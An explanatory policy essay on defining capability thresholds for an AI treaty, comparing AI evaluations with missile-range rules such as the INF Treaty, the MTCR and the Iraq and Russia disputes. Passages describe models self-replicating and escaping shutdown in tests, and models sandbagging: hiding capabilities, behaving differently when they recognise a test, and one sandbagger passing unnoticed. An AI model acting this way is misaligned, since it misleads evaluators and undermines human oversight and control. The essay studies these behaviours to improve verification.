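The two institutions reached opposite verdicts mainly because they defined the red line differently. Pan and colleagues hold that a system crosses it by creating one live, separate copy of itself. Shanghai AI Lab holds that a system must replicate without authorisation and on a scale, or in a way, that causes widespread and critical disruption to digital infrastructure. The laboratory says that current sandbox tests, which run in closed environments, can't measure this. It calls for large, realistic simulations and for infrastructure engineers and security experts to judge the results.

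Other definitions would give other answers. In the version that Pan and colleagues quote, one way for a model to reach OpenAI's "critical" level was to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. Fudan's systems didn't have to earn money or leave the laboratory. A statement by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others, which the study also quotes, holds that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Fudan's researchers explicitly asked for the copies but gave no assistance. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's red line is a rule about behaviour that would forbid any attempt at self-replication, even a failed one.

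No elicitation standard can settle which of these definitions to use. Even if Fudan and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had watched the same nine successful Qwen trials and agreed on every detail, they could still have disagreed about whether Qwen had crossed a red line.

Companies have also changed how their own rules treat replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from that set of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. A company can make such changes alone, but a state that has signed a treaty would need the other parties to agree.

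## Can a test show that a model lacks a capability?

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both failed all ten trials of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's hardest replication task, which required them to escape repeated shutdowns by setting up a separate service. One success would have proved that a model could do it, provided the testers had checked that it didn't cheat. The failures prove only that the models didn't escape with that scaffold, those instructions and ten tries.

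This asymmetry is easy to write in symbols. Let T be the set of methods a tester tried, where a method is a particular combination of prompt, scaffold, fine-tuning and attempt budget. Let A be the set of all available methods, including those the tester didn't try or doesn't know about. If s(m) is the model's score with method m, the tester reports the highest s(m) in T, while a capability trigger is usually meant to depend on the highest s(m) in A. Every method in T is also in A, so:

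Highest score in T ≤ highest score in A

The difference between the two sides is the elicitation gap. Each new method can raise the left side or leave it unchanged. Even a tester who found the best method in A could not know it was the best.

A model can also fail by chance, which is a smaller problem that more trials can solve. Ten failures in a row are compatible with quite a high success rate, since a model that succeeds in 26% of trials will still produce such a run about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). After 300 failures in a row, a tester could be about 95% confident that the success rate was below 1%, but only for the method used in those trials.

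### The case against upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They think more thorough testing wouldn't solve the problem, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best performance out of a model.

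The main example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another team, Project Naptime, later gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. If a treaty had set its threshold at 50%, a regulator relying on the original result would have cleared a model that could exploit every buffer overflow in the test.

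Barnett and Thiergart argue that showing a model lacks some of the skills a complex capability requires may not rule out that capability, because models can learn from material they read while working on a task. A model that narrowly fails a test of each skill might pick up what it is missing and complete the whole task. They also doubt that easier "precursor" skills will always appear before the dangerous capability. A better training method or scaffold could produce both at once, and then a test of the easier skill would give no warning.

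Testers can also overlook a danger entirely. For example, a language model trained partly on genetic data might identify biological threats that no human expert would think to ask about.

A model's failure on a test is still some evidence that it lacks the capability. Suppose a government puts the chance that a model has some capability at 50% before testing. If the tests would reveal the capability 90% of the time when it is there, a failure lowers that chance to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If they would reveal it only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85). In these terms, Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody knows whether a given test is more like the first or the second. They conclude that governments should not rely mainly on tests, and should set red lines much more conservatively than they would if tests were reliable, which amounts to a safety margin.

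The one exception they allow is that tests could in principle show that people can't misuse a model in a particular way, if the testers are better than any attacker at finding dangerous capabilities.

### The case for upper bounds under stated conditions

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, develops this exception into a full argument. It defines a capability evaluation as one that sets an upper limit on the harm from particular models in a particular deployment (the setting in which people use them). This is a much narrower claim than one about what a model could ever do by any method.

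In the notation above, let D be the set of methods that the people in that deployment could use. Testers don't have to find the best method in A. They only need a method that works at least as well as the best one in D:

Highest score in T ≥ highest score in D

If evaluators can elicit a capability at least as well as the people who might misuse the model, a low test score is an upper bound on what those people could achieve. For example, Redwood Research imagines 100 full-time contractors trying to misuse a model on the developer's behalf. The contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try the same thing, and each is probably more skilled, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists probably will too.

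The argument depends on four conditions.

| Condition | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model and the setting in which people use it stay the same | Someone develops a better scaffold after the test |
| The testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for | An attacker finds a method that the testers missed |
| The model isn't underperforming, or training has stopped it from doing so | The model does better in use than it did in the test |
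| The test tasks are a good substitute for the dangerous ones | The model fails the test but can do the real thing, or the tasks are too easy to show how far its abilities extend |

### Fixed deployments and stronger testers

Scaffolds and training methods keep improving, so no deployment stays fixed for long. Redwood Research proposes treating a deployment as a series of short fixed periods and testing again as methods improve. Testers can use every improvement that outsiders publish, so they don't have to be more inventive than all outsiders combined. Epoch AI retested models on programming tasks when it upgraded its scaffold. A treaty body would have to do the same for dangerous capabilities, and a finding that a model was below the threshold would need an expiry date.

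Retesting a model helps only if someone can still act on the result. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it, but a developer that has published the weights can do neither. Publication also lets the whole machine-learning research community work on the model, and Redwood Research thinks a developer probably couldn't assemble a team to stand in for that community. Theft has much the same effect as publication. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe determined states could already steal the weights of frontier models. A treaty that accepted low scores as proof of safety would therefore also need rules on computer security.

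Developers can give testers advantages over outside attackers, such as permission to fine-tune the model or a version without safety training. With these, good testers can probably outperform amateurs. They may not outperform a hostile government, and they can't easily check, because states keep their best methods secret. The assumption that testers outperform attackers is therefore plausible for rules against misuse by lone criminals but doubtful for misuse by states.

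Comparing testers with human attackers also doesn't help much to assess self-replication or other things a model might do on its own. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system pursuing its own aims might use abilities that no human had elicited. For these risks, the upper bound depends on whether the model showed the testers its full ability.

### Experiments with hidden capabilities

Sandbagging means concealing a capability during a test by deliberately doing badly. A model might do this as part of its own strategy, or because its developer trained it to. Safety training meant to remove a dangerous capability may also accidentally hide it instead. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) compares a developer that hides capabilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. Rival states would have good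 reason to worry about similar concealment.

Researchers find out how well testers can recover a hidden capability by hiding one themselves. Because they know what the model can do, they can compare that with what the testers find. This gives some evidence of how often a test would reveal a capability that is there, the figure missing from Barnett and Thiergart's dispute with the optimists.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password. Fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the lost performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one subject also tended to restore performance in others, even when each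 subject had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model surpassed that model but often remained well below its own full ability. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model initially produced few correct answers to learn from.

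Greenblatt and colleagues didn't measure how well prompting works, because they had made no special effort to build models that resisted it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did test prompting, in a contest between two teams of researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. One team prepared five models, two that hid some of their abilities and three that were harmless. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging. To mislead them, the first team gave some of the models odd habits, such as switching languages.

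In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but they classified only one of the five models correctly. They also wrote that they were confident only one model should be deployed, but that model was one of the two sandbaggers. Prompting raised scores unpredictably, and this sandbagger gained less from it than some harmless models.

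In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly, but fine-tuning was much better at recovering the hidden abilities. Training on one correct example of a test task restored full performance in both sandbaggers. The researchers learned this about one of them only after the contest, because the testers ran out of time before trying it on the hacking tasks where that model underperformed.

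Fine-tuning helped far more with recovering abilities than with identifying sandbaggers, because it also improved some models that weren't sandbagging. One of them gained 10 percentage points on a difficult science test. This matters less for a capability trigger than it did in the contest, because the trigger depends on what the model can do, not whether it was sandbagging. It would matter a great deal if one state accused another of cheating.

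Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. The password raised the second sandbagger's score on the hacking tasks by 13 points, while fine-tuning raised it by about 35. The extra 22 or so points may reflect skills the model learned from the tester's training, so a developer could object to counting them as capabilities it already had.

The contest also showed how hard it is to prove that a model really is weak. One of the harmless models was a copy of a small model, padded with extra layers that made it look larger without changing what it could do. The testers expected more of a model that size and reported 95% confidence that it was sandbagging. The rules encouraged them to state high confidence. They also had no time to try fine-tuning, which later analysis suggested would probably have changed their minds. A state whose model really was weak could face the same suspicion.

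Given these results, fine-tuning looks essential for any test meant to support an upper bound on capability. The results don't provide a general recovery rate, because Taylor and colleagues studied only ten models, including five in a practice round, with one team of testers. Models trained to respond to a password may also be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that its newest model resisted prompting and partly resisted further training, whereas earlier models with hidden capabilities were easy to unlock.

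To rule out a dangerous capability, testers may also need correct examples of the dangerous task itself. Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a different task could miss a model that underperformed on only one kind of task, and that training models not to refuse requests did not recover the missing performance. Experts can write examples for known kinds of software flaw, but nobody can write them for an attack that no human has thought of.

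Human examples may also be the wrong ones for a model to copy. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to work like the experts might do worse than it would with its own approach, and a tester could mistake the lower performance for a limit on its ability.

### Could testers rule out sandbagging?

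Testers might avoid some of these difficulties if they could show that a model was unlikely to be sandbagging. Redwood Research suggests looking for evidence that the model can't think of sandbagging as a strategy, that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or that it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models normally do.

The first kind of evidence has become less convincing. Redwood Research thought that the models of its time could barely do such reasoning, and not reliably. Taylor and colleagues say that frontier models already have many of the abilities that sandbagging requires. They can show awareness that they are in a test, behave differently during one, and adjust their performance to resemble a weaker system's. Testers can therefore no longer assume that a model is unable to sandbag, though this doesn't mean that models do so in ordinary tests.

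An ordinary pattern of results isn't conclusive either. In the contest, the testers found nothing suspicious in the transcripts of the sandbagger they had wanted to deploy. Its mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model.

Recognising a test can also distort a model's score even if the model has no plan to hide a capability. If it is more cautious when it thinks it is being tested, its score may understate what it would do elsewhere. Fine-tuning for high performance may overcome this in a capability test, but not in a test of propensity.

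When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it used an AI model to review GPT-5's reasoning and asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and the answers increased its confidence that its results weren't misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work. The reasoning and the answers both came from a cooperative developer. If one state were inspecting a rival's model, the checklist answers would come from the party with the most to gain from a low score, and the inspector might not get to see the reasoning.

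### When the test is too easy

A test can also fail to set an upper bound because the model does too well on it. If a model solves every task, the tester knows that it can do at least that much, but not how much more. This matters if the legal threshold is higher than the hardest tasks, because the tester can't show that the model is below it. If the threshold is within the range of the test, the model has clearly crossed it, so the missing upper bound doesn't matter.

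METR has run into this limit when measuring time horizons. It finds a model's 50% time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time each task takes a skilled human. To locate the 50% point accurately, METR needs long tasks that the model fails as well as shorter ones that it completes.

METR (2026) expanded its task set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took a human eight hours or more. METR (2026) noted in March that none took more than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the model having nearly reached the limit of the test.

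The top of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the curve to lengths that METR never tested. It is also much further from the estimate than the bottom (5.5 times the estimate, compared with less than half of it), because the test had plenty of tasks that Claude could do and few that it couldn't. The choice of curve adds more uncertainty. METR found that reasonable alternatives would lower the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. David Rein of METR, quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

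On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a treaty had set its threshold at 20 hours, METR could not have shown with any confidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was below it. Repeating the same tasks would have reduced the effect of chance in individual runs, but METR needed longer tasks to measure reliably above 16 hours.

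METR has since added new tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some would take humans far longer than any in the original set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results on 20 November, so the 16-hour warning applies to the earlier set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

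At that rate, the length would grow from one working week to about ten in a year. METR times most of its tasks by paying skilled people to attempt them, so a test that remained too hard for the models would soon need people to spend months on a single task. The alternative is to estimate how long a task would take. Cotra says METR already does this more often for long tasks, which makes the results less certain.

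The new tests also include work that requires judgement, on which models still do badly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. This doesn't prove that models can't yet automate AI research, though a government might want to cite it as proof. Reinforcement learning is hard to use when nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good, so testers can't easily find out whether more training would help. Failure on these tasks is therefore weaker evidence of a missing capability than failure on a programming task, where testers can mark thousands of answers automatically and train the model on the best ones.

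## How do missile agreements choose between tested and achievable range?

A missile test, like an AI test, establishes only a minimum capability. A missile that has flown 400 km can fly at least that far, but it might be able to fly 600 km with more fuel or a lighter warhead. Governments that wanted to limit missiles by range therefore had to decide whether to count the distance a missile had flown or the distance it could fly. They have tried both approaches, and one treaty included both.

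### Two rules in one treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts along an arc. A cruise missile flies more like a small pilotless aircraft, with its engine running the whole way.

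Article VII of the INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) defined range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. A ballistic missile's range was "the maximum range to which it has been tested". A cruise missile's was the greatest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along the ground beneath its flight path. So a ballistic missile that could fly 700 km was legal if its longest test was 450 km, but a cruise missile with the same two figures was not. Neither rule applied to missiles the treaty listed by name, such as the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20, because the two sides already agreed on how to classify them.

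The treaty doesn't explain why it used two rules, but they may reflect differences between the missiles. Ballistic missile tests are hard to hide because other countries can track them with radar and satellites, and an army is unlikely to rely on a missile at a distance it has never tried. Both sides could therefore observe the tested range, and it was probably close to the range that mattered in a war. Using it also avoided an argument about how far the missile would go with a different warhead.

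A test reveals much less about a cruise missile's range, because the tester can end the flight with fuel left in the tank or make the missile fly in circles. Iraq later tested a drone, the RPV-20, by programming it to fly in circuits, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq's weapons from 2002. The Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, says the maximum range of cruise missiles is also hard to determine because they are relatively easy to modify.

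Each rule had a weakness. Under the tested-range rule, a state could build a ballistic missile capable of flying 700 km and avoid the treaty by never testing it beyond 499 km. A ballistic missile that had once flown 5,600 km was also outside the treaty, even if the army meant to use it at 2,000 km. The fuel rule closed these gaps for cruise missiles, but applying it required information held by the state that owned the missile: how much fuel it carried and how quickly the engine used it.

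### Full tanks, the best path and no wind

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement among 35 countries to coordinate their missile export controls. An exporter has to consider what a buyer could do with a missile, so the regime counts achievable range for every kind of missile.

The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines range as the maximum distance a system can travel in stable flight, measured over the Earth's surface. The calculation is based on the system's design and assumes full tanks and a standard atmosphere with no wind. It also assumes that a rocket follows the trajectory that carries it farthest, and that a cruise missile or drone flies one way at the speed and height that use the least fuel.

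Range under the MTCR's definition doesn't depend on operational limits. For example, Iraq declared that it had designed a remotely piloted version of its L-29 training aircraft to fly about 80 km, because the ground control station couldn't reach any farther. Under the MTCR's definition, the aircraft's range is however far its fuel would take it.

The strictest export controls apply to a complete missile that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. Payload means everything the missile carries that doesn't keep it flying, mainly the warhead. A lighter payload lets the same missile fly farther, so under the annex, governments should consider how a buyer could trade off payload and range.

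An invented rocket shows how this works. It has 1,200 kg of structure and 2,400 kg of fuel, and its exhaust leaves the engine at 2,000 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance, gravity during the burn and the curvature of the Earth, two textbook formulas give its range:

Final speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass when the fuel runs out)

Maximum range = (final speed)² ÷ 9.81

| Payload | Mass at launch | Mass when the fuel runs out | Final speed | Maximum range |
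|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 4,400 kg | 2,000 kg | 1,577 m/s | 253 km |
| 500 kg | 4,100 kg | 1,700 kg | 1,761 m/s | 316 km |
| None | 3,600 kg | 1,200 kg | 2,197 m/s | 492 km |

The strictest controls apply to this rocket, even though a manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as carrying 800 kg for 253 km, short of the 300 km line. A buyer could reduce the warhead to 500 kg, and the rocket could then carry it 316 km.

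In the 1980s, Iraq lengthened the tanks of its Soviet-made Scud-B missiles to hold another 1,040 kg of propellant and cut the explosive from 800 kg to 190 kg. These changes increased the range from 280 km to 600 km, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Missile Program Profile*. The MTCR's calculation is based on the maximum range of a missile's existing design, so it would allow for the lighter warhead but not for the longer tanks.

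### Iraq's Al Samoud 2

After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council resolution 687 banned Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range over 150 km. The monitoring plan the Council approved later that year extended the ban to any unmanned delivery system "capable of" exceeding 150 km, regardless of payload. This was stricter than the MTCR's limit, because Iraq couldn't justify a missile by promising to put a heavy warhead on it.

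Iraq could still develop shorter-range missiles, and it designed them to fall just under the limit. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that many of the designs it showed inspectors had theoretical ranges of 149.7 or 149.8 km.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. While they were away, Iraq developed two missiles, the Al Samoud 2 and the Al Fatah. The Al Samoud 2 exceeded 150 km in 13 of 40 tests, according to *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*. Its longest flight was 183 km, as UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in *An Update on Inspection* (2003).

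Iraq told the inspectors that the final version would have a range below 150 km. This defence had some support, since the missile was still under development and 27 of the 40 flights had stayed within the limit. UNMOVIC accepted that flight results depend on weather, payload, fuel load and engine burn time, and that a developer can change most of these later. But Iraq had already given some of the missiles to its armed forces.

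Blix didn't treat the 183 km flight as conclusive. He called a panel of experts from China, France, Germany, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States, who met in New York on 10 and 11 February 2003. The panel had four computer simulations of the missile's range, which experts from four countries had run separately using Iraq's own figures (Blix, 2003, *Text of Chief U.N. Inspector's Letter*). It concluded unanimously that both declared variants could exceed 150 km. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003) called them "inherently capable" of doing so.

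Because the ban covered the range the missile was capable of, Iraq could not defend the missile by pointing to its plans or to the 27 shorter tests. It could have done so if the ban had covered the range Iraq intended or the range of a typical flight. On 21 February, UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles. Iraq had declared 97 of them, and inspectors had supervised the destruction of 72 by the time they withdrew in March, shortly before the American-led invasion.

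The Al Fatah had also exceeded the limit in tests, with a longest flight of 161 km, but the panel wanted clearer data before judging what the missile could do. The inspectors withdrew before they got an answer. Under the INF Treaty's rule for ballistic missiles, a single flight over the limit would have been enough to ban each of the two missiles, without a panel. A rule about achievable range is stricter in principle, but it can take longer to apply because inspectors need more information.

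UNMOVIC also considered how Iraq might modify the Al Samoud 2. The missile was 760 mm wide, up from 500 mm in the previous version, which left room for a second engine. Iraq could also have lengthened the tanks, built a larger engine or added a booster. UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) reports no evidence that Iraq was fitting a second engine, a larger one or longer tanks, although some items that might have belonged to a booster needed explaining. The commission had banned the missile for what it could do as built and treated the possible modifications as things to watch for.

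Earlier inspectors reduced their dependence on range estimates by also restricting how missiles were built. In 1994 they limited the diameter of Iraq's liquid-fuelled missiles to 600 mm, and in 1997 they banned the use of parts from the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile, in missiles meant for ground targets. An inspector can measure a diameter directly, and the result doesn't depend on the weather during a flight. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005) concludes that range alone is not a sufficient criterion for a missile under development, and that such additional limits worked. Iraq never formally accepted the limits but kept to them until the inspectors left in 1998. It was also under sanctions and had lost a war, so the limits might have worked less well on a state that could refuse inspection.

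### Russia's 9M729

The United States raised concerns about a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2013 and made them public a year later, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The dispute was about whether the missile's range exceeded 500 km.

The American case that Russia had violated the INF Treaty depended on combining two sets of tests. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to use the missile only at sea or in the air. Coats, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, said that Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Neither set of flights would look like a violation on its own, but together, in his account, they gave Russia a missile that could fly a prohibited distance from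 a mobile launcher.

The head of Russia's artillery forces said at a briefing in Moscow that the missile's maximum range was 480 km, according to AFP's *Russia says range of disputed missile is allowed under INF treaty* (2019). The Russian state news agency TASS reported the supporting evidence, a launch on 18 September 2017 in which the missile flew less than 480 km "at its maximum range".

Under the fuel rule, a flight of 480 km did not establish a missile's maximum range unless the tank was empty at the end, and outsiders could not check that. The rule also made the size of the tank important. When Russia displayed the 9M729 in January 2019, a reader commenting on *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) studied a slide for signs that the missile was larger than the similar 9M728 and might therefore hold more fuel.

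The American argument also had a weakness, because it depended on the missile in the long flights being the same type as the one on the trucks, and the United States didn't publish the data that would have proved this. According to *9M729 (SSC-8)*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the 9M729 is probably a land-based version of a naval missile, so long flights from a fixed launcher could have had an innocent explanation. Coats said that Russia refused to answer questions about those flights and kept asking how the United States had detected the violation.

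A different definition wouldn't have resolved this. If Coats was right about the long flights, the 9M729 broke the limit under both of the treaty's rules, because it had flown more than 500 km and could do so again. The missile was legal under both if Russia was right. The two governments had no way to establish the facts together, since the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

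More evidence came after the INF Treaty had collapsed. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had fired the 9M729 at his country 23 times between late August and the end of October 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025).

### "Capable of" and "designed to be capable of"

Two Security Council resolutions on Iran show how the word "designed" can change which missiles a restriction covers. Resolution 1929, from 2010, ordered Iran not to undertake any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement, only called upon Iran to refrain from such activity, and it covered only missiles "designed to be capable of" delivering nuclear weapons.

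The MTCR's annex draws a similar distinction, though it doesn't discuss these resolutions. Equipment is "capable of" a purpose if it is suitable for it, even if nobody configured it that way. For example, any memory circuit built to military specifications is "capable of" operating in a missile's guidance system. Equipment is "designed or modified" for a purpose if somebody gave it properties that make it fit for that purpose, even if it has other uses.

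Under resolution 1929, adopted in 2010, an engineer could judge a missile largely by how much it could carry and how far. Resolution 2231 also made the missile's purpose relevant, and establishing that might require warhead drawings or records of what the designers had been asked to build. Britain, France and Germany pointed out that some of Iran's missiles exceeded the MTCR's line of 300 km and 500 kg and argued that this made them capable of carrying nuclear weapons. Iran replied that it had designed them for conventional warheads, which would not have mattered under resolution 1929, and Russia said that nobody had proved otherwise.

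In September 2025 the three European governments used a procedure in resolution 2231 to restore the earlier resolutions, including 1929. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move, so the parties now disagree about which wording applies as well as what it means.

A rule based on what an AI model was designed to do would defeat most of the purpose of a capability trigger. A developer could truthfully say that it had designed a model to help programmers, even if the same model could break into a bank's computers. The MTCR's reading of "capable of" would cover too much, because almost any good programming model is suitable for some part of a cyberattack, much as almost any good memory circuit is suitable for a missile. An AI treaty would have to specify which whole task a model must be able to complete before the rule applies.

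### How far the comparison with AI goes

The MTCR's definition of range is still a useful model for drafting. It lists the conditions for calculating how far a missile can go, so that two countries can get the same answer. Some of these conditions, such as perfectly still air, will never be met in a real flight. Most of them have a rough equivalent in AI testing.

| Missile | Nearest equivalent in an AI test | Where the comparison fails |
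|---|---|---|
| Full tanks | A large attempt budget | A tank has a fixed size, while a tester can always pay for more tries |
| The trajectory that gives the longest range | The best prompt and scaffold | Engineers can calculate the best trajectory, but nobody can calculate the best scaffold |
| Ignoring the limits of a radio link | Ignoring refusals and usage limits | Usage limits may really restrict misuse while the developer keeps the weights |
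| Longer tanks or a new engine | Fine-tuning | Rebuilding a missile takes a factory, while fine-tuning may take only a rented computer |

The biggest difference is that physics limits what a missile can do. A rocket can't get more energy from its fuel than the fuel contains, and textbooks give the equations for calculating range from fuel, weight and thrust. This is why specialists from six countries could agree about the Al Samoud 2 in two days, even though several of those countries were bitterly divided over whether to invade Iraq.

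Testers have no comparable theory for calculating the most they could get out of a model. Nobody could have calculated from GPT-4 Turbo's original score on buffer overflows, for example, how much better it would do with Project Naptime's scaffold. Four teams testing the same model might get different results, whereas four teams simulating a missile from the same data should get similar ones.

UNMOVIC's inspectors in Iraq found it easy to classify the Scud-B and the rebuilt Al Hussein, with ranges of about 300 and 600 km, but UNMOVIC said that a missile with a range close to the 150 km limit required expert evaluation. If specialists with textbook equations and the manufacturer's data had difficulty near the limit, AI evaluators will have more difficulty near theirs.

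Missiles also stay the same after a test unless somebody rebuilds them, which is slow and conspicuous. To turn Scuds into longer-range Al Husseins, Iraq used several factories, bought 378 more Scuds and used up more than 50 in testing. At first it needed two or three Scuds to make each new missile. An inspector has a reasonable chance of noticing a programme of that size. A model can become more capable without any change to its weights if someone gives it a better scaffold, which is software that anyone can copy. Inspectors could come back the next day, find the same weights and be wrong about what the model can do.

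Tested range is an even worse fit for AI. It suited ballistic missiles because outsiders could watch the tests, and because an army couldn't count on a missile it had never tested at long range. Model tests happen inside data centres, where satellites can't observe them. A company can also sell a model for office work without testing whether it can attack a power grid, and the model may be able to do so anyway. If an AI treaty counted only what a model had done in a test, a state could stay below the line by not running the test. Negotiators therefore have to consider what a model could do, and choose between counting what testers could elicit with realistic effort and counting what is merely possible.

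The two disputes also suggest that a theory of AI capability, even if someone found one, wouldn't be enough to settle such disputes. The physics of flight was the same in both cases, but UNMOVIC reached a decision within three months of returning to Iraq because Iraq had to admit inspectors and hand over its data, and because the Security Council had given the commission authority to act. The United States and Russia argued about the 9M729 for six years, and neither could force the other to open a fuel tank for inspection. Rival AI powers would be closer to the position of the United States and Russia.

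## Should the law count capability that is shown, reachable or merely possible?

The INF Treaty defined a ballistic missile's range as the farthest it had flown and a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly. Nobody can calculate the most an AI model could do, so negotiators of an AI treaty have three options. They could count what a model has been observed to do, what a competent team could get it to do with realistic effort, or what it might do by some method nobody has found yet.

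The invented treaty from the start covered breaking into company networks and set the line at 20 of 40 practice tasks. Its trigger could use any of these clauses:

| Standard | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated capability | This article applies to a model that has completed at least 20 of the 40 tasks in a recorded test. |
| Reasonably elicitable capability | This article applies to a model that a competent team could bring to at least 20 of the 40 tasks with a reasonable amount of work. |
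| Merely possible capability | This article applies to a model that could complete at least 20 of the 40 tasks by any method, known or unknown. |

Suppose a new model completes 14 tasks in the standard test. A team of specialists then spends two weeks improving the prompts and the scaffold and fine-tuning the model, and it completes 22. Some unknown method might bring it to 30 or 40. If two weeks of specialist work counts as reasonable, the clauses apply as follows:

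| Result | Demonstrated | Reasonably elicitable | Merely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 tasks in the standard test, before the specialists start | Below the line | Above the line, though nobody knows it yet | Above the line |
| 22 tasks after the specialists' two weeks | Above the line | Above the line | Above the line |
| If the specialists had reached only 19 tasks | Below the line | Below the line | Probably above, since an unknown method would need to add only one task |

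Once the specialists have finished, the model has demonstrated the capability, so the first two clauses have the same result. They differ if nobody hires the specialists. The first clause then imposes no duties on the developer, but under the second, the model has been over the threshold since training ended, and the developer has been failing to meet its duties, knowingly or not.

### Demonstrated capability

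A breach is easiest to prove when the law counts only demonstrated capability. The accusing state can produce the record of a successful run, and other states can repeat the run. The developer also knows its legal position, because nobody can hold it responsible for a result that no one has obtained.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose a rule of this kind. An AI company would have to strengthen its safeguards if a model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at least once, using up to 100 million tokens. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI added safeguards because GPT-5.5 had reached a threshold in its own policy. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it required nothing in response to the stronger model. The proposed rule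 would have covered both models.

A rule that counts only shown capability would not have covered Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten of its runs. The rule would treat Opus the same way whether the model lacked the ability or only needed a better scaffold.

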